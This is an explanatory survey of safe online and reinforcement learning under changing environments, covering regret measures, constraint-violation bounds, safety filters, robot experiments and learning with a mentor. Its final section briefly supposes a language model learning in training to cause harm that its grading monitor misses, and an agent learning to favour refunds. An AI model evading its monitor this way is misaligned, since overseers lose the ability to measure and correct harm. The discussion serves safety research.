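When a loss has many valleys, finding its lowest point may be impractical even if the loss never changes. *A Stationarity-Based Regret Framework for Time-Varying Nonconvex Composite Optimization* (Hallak, November 2026) therefore measures how far each setting is from a stationary point instead of comparing losses. At a stationary point, the gradient is zero or pushes only against the edge of the permitted range. Away from the edges, the regret is the sum of the gradients' sizes. For convex losses, slow growth in this sum also guarantees slow growth in dynamic regret.

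Without limits on how the losses change, an adversary can make this sum grow in proportion to T for any algorithm. Hallak therefore assumes that the total change in the gradients grows no faster than T^a for some a below 1, where each round's change is the largest at any setting. One method takes repeated gradient steps on the latest loss until its gradient is almost zero. In the next round, the gradient at that point is at most the small remainder plus the change in the gradient, so the regret grows as T^a. With only one gradient step per round, the guarantee weakens to T^((1+a)/2).

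For a = ½ and T = 10,000, these rates are 0.01 and 0.1 per round, up to constants. Achieving the better rate takes on the order of T² gradient calculations, or 100 million instead of 10,000.

Earlier work on non-convex losses measured stationarity on the average of the most recent losses. Hallak shows that this can hide complete failure. If the loss is linear in θ, with a slope that alternates between +M and −M, and θ lies between −1 and 1, the average loss over an even number of rounds is flat. A learner that stays at 0 then gets a perfect score on this measure, but its loss in each round is M higher than that of the best setting for that round.

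Averaging is useful, however, because it removes noise. If each round's loss comes from a new mini-batch, the gradients differ between rounds even when the underlying data never change. Their total change then grows in proportion to T, which violates Hallak's assumption. The measure has the same weakness as comparing a learner with every random reading.

A stationary point can also be a poor solution. The earlier network with two identical units, which could output only the average of its two readings, is stuck at such a point. Its gradients are all zero when averaged over the data, so its regret under Hallak's measure is zero.

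### What fails for deep networks

None of the convex bounds applies directly to a deep network, because the network's loss can lie below its tangent, so the first step of the derivation fails. Averaging settings, as Ader does, also becomes risky. Suppose one two-unit network carries the first reading in unit 1 and the second in unit 2, and another swaps the units. Both networks output each reading perfectly. Averaging their weights sets all eight to ½, which produces the network that can output only the average of the two readings.

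Ordinary training sets no limits on the weights, so there is no finite D. A developer could impose limits, but the bound would still be very weak. With a billion parameters, each between −1 and 1, D is about 63,000. If G is 1, the static bound GD√T averages less than 1 per round only after 4 billion rounds.

Regret becomes misleading when the losses depend on the learner, as they do under self-caused drift. It compares the learner with other settings on the losses that occurred, but those settings would have produced different losses. In the earlier example of the shrinking shelf, the total dynamic regret of retraining, measured against the best setting for each round, never exceeds 0.056. Yet the shop earns 0.83 over 1,000 rounds, while a full shelf would have earned 300.

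Regret can also make a learner look worse than it is. *Online Convex Programming*, a 2018 blog post, describes an adversary that sets the loss after seeing the learner's choice, a number between 0 and 1. The loss for any number θ is θ if the learner chose at least ½, and 1 − θ otherwise. The earlier prediction with a jump at ½ follows the same rule. A learner that always chooses ½ loses ½ per round, and no other fixed choice would do better against this adversary. Yet its regret over T rounds is T/2, because 0 has no loss under the loss functions that occurred.

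Hallak extends the non-convex bounds to games, in which each player's loss changes because the others move. If the total movement of all the players grows more slowly than T, then in some round every player is close to a stationary point. But this assumes that the players gradually stop moving, and learners that keep reacting to one another may never stop.

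## Keeping within safety limits while the environment changes

Regret measures a learner's total loss, which may leave out the harm the learner does. To count harm separately, write c_t(θ) for the amount by which setting θ exceeds a safety limit in round t, so that θ is safe whenever c_t(θ) is zero or less. The cumulative constraint violation is then

Σ max(c_t(θ_t), 0),

which adds up the excesses and gives no credit for rounds spent well inside the limit.

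Theorists usually count a total violation of order √T over T rounds as a success, because the average violation per round falls to zero as T grows. Over a million rounds, however, such a total still allows about 1,000 violations of size 1, an average of only 0.001 per round. If each violation is a dangerous dose of a drug given to a different patient, about 1,000 patients receive one.

*Breaking the O(√T) Cumulative Constraint Violation Barrier while Achieving O(√T) Static Regret* (Balasundaram, Mahendran and Vaze, 2026) proves that a learner with two parameters can guarantee a total constraint violation below order √T while keeping its static regret at order √T. Many researchers had believed this was impossible for any learner with two or more parameters. The total violation is at most 4GD × T^(1/3), where T is the number of rounds, G is the steepest slope and D is the width of the permitted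 range. With G = D = 1, this limit is 400 after a million rounds.

The learner takes a gradient step and then moves to the nearest setting that satisfies every limit seen so far. With one parameter, the permitted settings form an interval. If a new limit leaves the learner a distance p outside the permitted interval, the interval shrinks by at least p, so the sum of these distances cannot exceed the interval's original length. With two parameters, each violation reduces either the area or the perimeter of the permitted region, and both are finite.

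This argument works only if at least one setting satisfies every limit from the first round to the last. It suits a learner discovering fixed limits one at a time, but doesn't cover a reservoir that has to stay low in the flood season and high in the dry season.

### Averages, totals, probabilities and single steps

A safety guarantee can take several forms, and they permit very different amounts of harm:

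| Limit on | Example | What it still permits |
|---|---|---|
| The average | at most 0.001 violations per round | 1,000 in a million rounds, possibly all in one week |
| The running total | at most √t violations by every round t | 100 by round 10,000 and 1,000 by round 1,000,000 |
| The probability | each update is safe with probability 95% | about 5 unsafe updates in 100, however bad they are |
| Every step | no violation in any round | none |

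A bound on the running total of constraint violations is stricter than a bound on their average only if it holds throughout the run. Earlier methods had to know the length of the run, T, in advance and bounded the total only at the end. *Optimal Anytime Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* (2025) gives a method that doesn't need T and keeps the total violation to order √t at every time t, up to logarithmic factors.

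The third form comes from Seldonian algorithms. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) describes an early version in which the user chooses a minimum performance and the acceptable probability of falling below it. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) contrasts this with conformal methods, which keep the expected loss below a chosen level. Neither guarantee is always stronger. The first allows a 4 per cent chance of disaster if the acceptable probability is 5 per cent, while the second allows a small chance of a large loss if the expected loss stays low. Both also weaken with repetition. If each of 100 independent updates has a 95 per cent chance of being safe, the chance that all of them are safe is about 0.6 per cent.

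Regular patterns of change may allow lower totals. *Structure-Dependent Regret and Constraint Violation Bounds for Online Convex Optimization* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies limits that drift slowly, repeat in cycles or switch occasionally. If the limit changes by at most v per round, the paper's comparison of algorithms gives a total of order √(Tv) + Tv. For a million rounds, this is 110 at v = 0.0001 but about 1,030 at v = 0.001, which is no better than √T (1,000). The paper's bound for K sudden switches is of order √(KT), which is never below √T.

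Liu and colleagues' method reduced violations by up to 53 per cent on real data, in tests that included electricity scheduling and transformer loads. They acknowledge, though, that a bound of this kind guarantees only that the limit is met on average. A transformer can therefore still burn out, even if it overloads half as often.

### Why no learner can promise safety in general

In all these problems the learner chooses θ_t before it sees the limit for round t. Suppose that in each round it must pick setting A or B, and a fair coin then decides which one is safe. Any learner has a one in two chance of picking the unsafe setting. Its chance of getting through ten rounds without picking an unsafe setting is 1 in 1,024, even though a safe one exists in every round. If the environment can make any safe setting unsafe in a single unannounced step, past data don't help, and no algorithm can guarantee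 staying within the limit.

The argument fails if the learner gets a warning, or if it knows of a setting that will stay safe. A robot arm, for example, can usually stay safe by stopping, but an aircraft in flight can't. The learner must know the safe setting in advance. Balasundaram and colleagues assume only that one exists, and their learner still breaks limits while it finds out where they are.

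### Margins

If neither a warning nor a permanently safe setting is available, the learner needs an assumption about how fast limits can move. Suppose the limit tightens by at most v per step and the learner sees it k steps late. Then

c_t(θ) ≤ c_{t−k}(θ) + vk,

so any setting that was inside the old limit by at least vk is safe now.

For example, engineers might assume that a bridge's safe load falls by at most 0.5 tonnes a week, with inspection results arriving ten weeks late. If the latest result is 100 tonnes, they subtract 5 tonnes and allow a load of 95. All of this margin is necessary if the bridge has been weakening at the full 0.5 tonnes a week, but 5 tonnes of capacity go unused if it hasn't weakened at all. If the true rate is 0.6 tonnes a week, the bridge can now carry only 94 tonnes, and the rule keeps overloading it by one tonne for as long as the decline continues at that rate.

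Hamoud, Usmanova and Levy (2025), in *Safety in the Face of Adversity*, prove an upper bound on how much this can worsen performance when k = 1. In each round, their simplest algorithm picks the setting that would have had the lowest loss in the previous round while staying v inside the previous limit. It never breaks the limit, and its dynamic regret is at most of the order of √((V_f + V_c)T), where V_f and V_c are the total changes in the losses and the limits over T rounds. If the losses stay the same and the limit moves by v in every round, V_c is vT and the bound per round is of the order of √v, which is 0.1 for v = 0.01. The actual regret may be much lower, but the bound per round tends to zero only if the average change per round also tends to zero as T grows.

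The proof also requires a safe starting point and some slack, meaning that in every round at least one setting is inside the limit by a fixed amount. The margin has to fit within this slack. If no setting is ever more than 1 inside the limit and v is 0.01, the learner cannot certify any setting as safe once its information is more than 100 steps old.

Hamoud and colleagues give driving as an example, with rules such as never running a red light. However, traffic lights change abruptly, which their assumption rules out. The amber light makes this change manageable by warning drivers before the limit changes.

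### Testing an update against a forecast

Often nobody knows v, but a trend may be visible in past data. Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, use such trends to decide whether to replace a policy, the rule by which a reinforcement learner chooses actions. They call an update safe if the new policy will perform at least as well as an existing trusted one, with a probability that the user chooses. Their algorithm, SPIN, works as follows:

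1. It splits past data into two parts, one for finding a candidate policy and one for testing it.
2. For each past episode, it estimates how the candidate would have performed. If the old policy recommended a product 20 per cent of the time and the candidate would do so 60 per cent of the time, each such recommendation counts three times.
3. It fits a curve to these estimates and extends it to a future episode. To measure the uncertainty, it flips the signs of the fitting errors at random, refits the curve, and repeats this many times.
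4. It does the same for the trusted policy, and switches only if the candidate's lower bound is above the trusted policy's upper bound.

The forecast matters when a policy has a good average but its scores are falling. Suppose a candidate would have scored 10, 9, 8, 7 and 6 in the last five months, while the trusted policy scored 7 every month. The candidate's average of 8 is higher, but it would score 5 next month if the decline continues, so SPIN would keep the trusted policy.

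Chandak and colleagues tested SPIN on a simulated recommender system whose user had seasonal tastes. They set the acceptable failure rate at 5 per cent and averaged the results over 1,000 combinations of settings:

| Unsafe updates at each speed of change | None | Slow | Medium | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 0% | 4.7% | 6.4% | 6.6% |
| Safety test that assumes no change | 0% | 19.8% | 15.3% | 11.9% |
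| Forecast without a safety test | 9.4% | 37.6% | 40.2% | 38.6% |

The test that assumed no change did worst when change was slow, because slow change looked like stability. Fast change made the data so variable that this test rarely approved an update. SPIN slightly exceeded its target at the higher speeds. Its confidence intervals are exact only as the amount of data goes to infinity, and it reuses test data.

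SPIN also assumes that performance follows a smooth trend and that the learner's own actions do not cause the drift. The first assumption fails if a robot is damaged, and the second fails if a lender's quotes cause defaults. As Tomashevskiy notes, the method treats safety as performance and ignores any other limit. Its guarantee is also only relative to a trusted policy. In a second simulation, of diabetes treatment, that policy was the doctor's initial prescription. If the patient's response to insulin changes enough, the prescription may become dangerous, and SPIN would guarantee only to do no worse than it.

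### How fast the best action can change

Chandak and colleagues assumed smooth performance directly because small changes in the environment do not guarantee it. Rewards in a decision process add up over many steps, and so do the effects of a change. They prove that if the probabilities of moving between states change by at most ε per episode, and rewards stay the same and are no larger than R, a policy's total reward can change by up to

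λεR/(1 − λ)²

per episode, where λ is the discount. With λ = 0.99, R = 1 and ε = 0.001, this is 9.9, when the largest possible total is 100.

In *Geometry of Drifting MDPs with Path-Integral Stability Certificates*, Zhang, Imani and Lan (2026) calculate how far the values of the best policy can move as the environment drifts. If only rewards change, by at most r per step, each value moves by at most r/(1 − λ) per step. An action whose value exceeds the next best by g therefore stays best at least until the values have moved by g/2. With r = 0.001 and g = 0.5, this takes at least 25 steps at λ = 0.9 but can take as few as three at λ = 0.99. When two actions are nearly tied, a tiny drift can change which is best, and a machine that always takes the best action may suddenly behave differently.

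Zhang and colleagues use estimates of drift, acceleration and near-ties to adjust step sizes and planning effort. In their experiments this improved tracking, especially when the environment oscillated or the best action often switched. Their certificates cover the stability of the best policy but not its safety. The same calculation for a fixed policy, with costs in place of rewards, could provide the v needed for a safety margin.

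### Prices, masks and shields

Constrained reinforcement learning builds the limit into training, as a threshold d on expected cost. A common method puts a price p on cost. The learner maximises reward minus p times cost, and after each round the price changes by

p ← p + η(cost − d),

but never falls below zero.

The penalty weight can rise only while the learner exceeds the safety limit, so this kind of method can't respond to a sudden change in the environment without some violation. If the change means that the weight has to rise from 2 to 5, and the step size η is 0.1, the amounts by which the learner exceeds the limit must add up to at least 30 before it complies again. A larger η reduces this total but makes the weight, and therefore the behaviour, more likely to oscillate.

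*Provably Efficient Model-Free Algorithms for Non-stationary CMDPs* (2023) bounds both regret and constraint violation at order K^(7/8) over K episodes, without requiring the amount of drift to be known in advance. A version based on convex optimisation reduces this to K^(3/4). For a million episodes, the two bounds are about 178,000 and 32,000 before constants. Training against a slightly tighter limit can bring the violation down to zero over long enough runs. Tomashevskiy classifies such guarantees as holding in expectation, so a single episode may still exceed the limit.

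A safety filter instead checks each action before the machine carries it out. A filter for a car might allow acceleration only if the car could still stop before the next obstacle. At 20 metres per second, with braking of 8 metres per second squared, stopping takes 25 metres. Rain that halves the braking doubles this distance to 50 metres, and a filter that still uses the dry-road figure will allow actions that end in a crash. The fixed cap on the X-15-3's gain failed in the same way when the air grew denser.

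Tomashevskiy compares 11 methods for safe learning under change, and only two of them aim to enforce limits on individual states. A shield by Carr and colleagues lists all the states the machine could be in, given what it has observed, and uses the list to choose safe actions. A mask by Yuan and colleagues works backwards from the unsafe states to find the actions that lead to them, and replaces those actions with safe ones. Both methods need a description of what to avoid before the task begins, which designers rarely have for conditions they have not foreseen.

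Some of the other methods keep the learner in familiar conditions, where its old guarantees apply. This works as long as such conditions exist, but even slow drift can eventually eliminate them. Most of the methods also assume that performance or costs change smoothly. Tomashevskiy found no work that made the speed of adaptation itself a safety requirement.

### Robots that lose a leg

In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (April 2026), Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues tested how safely a learner behaves when it has to adapt repeatedly. A simulated two-legged "cheetah" and a four-legged "ant" had to run as far as possible without exceeding a speed limit. Every million time steps, the researchers removed or restored legs. In a third test, a robot arm turned off a tap, pushed a button and closed a drawer without knocking over a coffee mug, then repeated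 the sequence. The researchers measured safety in this test by how many degrees the mug tilted.

Each algorithm ran five times. PPO, a standard method, ignores cost. CPO restricts each update to keep the expected cost within the limit, and CPPO-PID applies an adjustable penalty to cost. The paper's own method, Safe EWC, subtracts five times the cost from the reward. It also penalises changes to parameters that mattered in earlier tasks, so the robot forgets less.

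| Method | Arm: tasks completed | Arm: total cost | Ant: reward | Ant: total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 89% | 112,210 | 3,282 | 9,181 |
| CPO | 85% | 68,818 | 2,709 | 886 |
| CPPO-PID | 1% | 18,057 | 2,689 | 801 |
| Safe EWC | 14% | 25,014 | 2,690 | 312 |

Safe EWC did well with the ant. With the arm, the methods with the lowest costs completed hardly any tasks. The arm's costs also varied so much, with a standard deviation of 245,724 for PPO, that the order of the methods there is uncertain. With the cheetah, CPO kept costs fairly low but forgot the most. When a task returned, CPO had lost 59 per cent of what it had gained, compared with 24 per cent for PPO and 18 per cent for Safe EWC.

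Violations rose at task changes even though the speed limit stayed the same. A robot with a missing leg needs different parameters to respect that limit, so c_t(θ) changes in one jump, and the impossibility argument applies the first time each kind of damage occurs. A learner with a good memory could have stayed safe when the arm returned to the button task, but CPO's violations rose again. Safe EWC avoided these spikes, perhaps partly because it attempted so little. The learners also had a signal that the task had changed. A cautious controller could use that signal to slow down until it had relearned how to move, but none of the algorithms did so.

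Coursey and colleagues conclude that existing methods cannot yet combine safety, performance and memory. Part of the conflict among these goals may come from the size of the penalty. The cheetah lost 5 points a step for exceeding the speed limit, while the arm lost 450 for a mug lying on its side. With a penalty that large, staying away from the mug may matter more than finishing the task, and a smaller penalty might have given a better balance.

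Another of their tests shows that a safety penalty can have no effect. They moved the penalty from the reward to the training loss, and violations rose from 393 to 6,422.6. They suggest that the penalty was too weak. But the reward, forgetting and cost matched those of the method with no cost penalty to every reported digit. A recorded cost is a fixed number, so adding it to the loss doesn't change the gradient.

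### When one mistake is too many

All these methods learn from violations or near-violations, so they don't help if the first violation is fatal. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study this case in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. In each round, the learner's action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the learner aims to maximise the product of these probabilities, which is the chance of surviving the whole run.

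An algorithm can be almost certain to break a safety limit even if its average risk per round tends to zero as the number of rounds, T, grows. If the risk is 1/√T in each round and the rounds are independent, then for T = 10,000 the risk is 1 per cent a round, and the chance of staying within the limit in every round is about 2 in 10⁴⁴. To keep the total risk near 1 per cent over those 10,000 rounds, the average risk per round must be about one in a million.

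The learner can't find safe actions by trying them, since any untried action might be disastrous. It can ask a mentor, who shows what they would do in the current situation. Plaut and colleagues assume that an action the mentor considers right in one situation is almost as safe in similar ones. But they prove that in the worst case, a learner that asks less and less often is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would.

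The learner can do much better if the mentor's behaviour follows a learnable pattern. Suppose the mentor brakes whenever an obstacle is closer than some fixed distance. The learner has asked about obstacles at 20 metres, where the mentor braked, and at 60 metres, where the mentor drove on. It can now act alone at 10 or 80 metres, but should ask at 40. If each answer halves the uncertain range, ten more questions reduce it from 40 metres to about 4 centimetres. An adversary could still place every obstacle inside that range, so the theorem for this kind of pattern assumes that situations do not concentrate too heavily in any small region. Under that assumption, both the total extra risk and the rate of asking tend to zero as the run gets longer.

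A follow-up, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), extends the approach to actions that permanently affect later situations. But the 2024 theorem requires the mentor's rule to stay fixed. If the road becomes icy and the learner's description of the situation leaves out ice, the mentor's old answers are wrong, and the learner has no reason to ask again.

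### Language models

These guarantees all require measuring the harm done by each output, which developers of language models mostly cannot do. They can use a second model to grade replies, but then any limit applies to the grades rather than to the harm itself. If the grader flags 80 per cent of harmful replies, a limit of 10 flagged replies per 100,000 allows 12.5 harmful ones. If the model learns during training to cause harm in ways that the grader misses, and the share flagged falls to 20 per cent, the same limit allows 50. Training on filtered conversations had a similar effect in the experiment with simulated users.

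Safety margins are also hard to apply. A harm such as growing dependence on a chatbot may take months to appear, which makes k large, and nobody has a bound on how much one update can increase the harm. Statistical tests for rare harms need a lot of recent data. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 reply in 100,000 is harmful, a developer needs about 300,000 replies, none of them harmful and all collected under conditions that still hold.

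SPIN's way of reusing old data fails on long texts because it multiplies the ratios between the new and old probabilities of every choice. If a new model is just 1 per cent more likely to choose each of 500 words, the reply is weighted about 145 times as heavily, so a few replies would dominate the estimate.

The methods are easier to apply to what an agent does than to what it writes. A filter outside the model can count money spent, files deleted and messages sent, but it can't determine whether a piece of advice will harm its reader. In the refund experiment, such a filter could have allowed at most 100 refunds of up to £50 each. The agent might still have learned to favour refunds, but it could not have given away more than £5,000. An agent can also ask a person before taking any action it can't undo.
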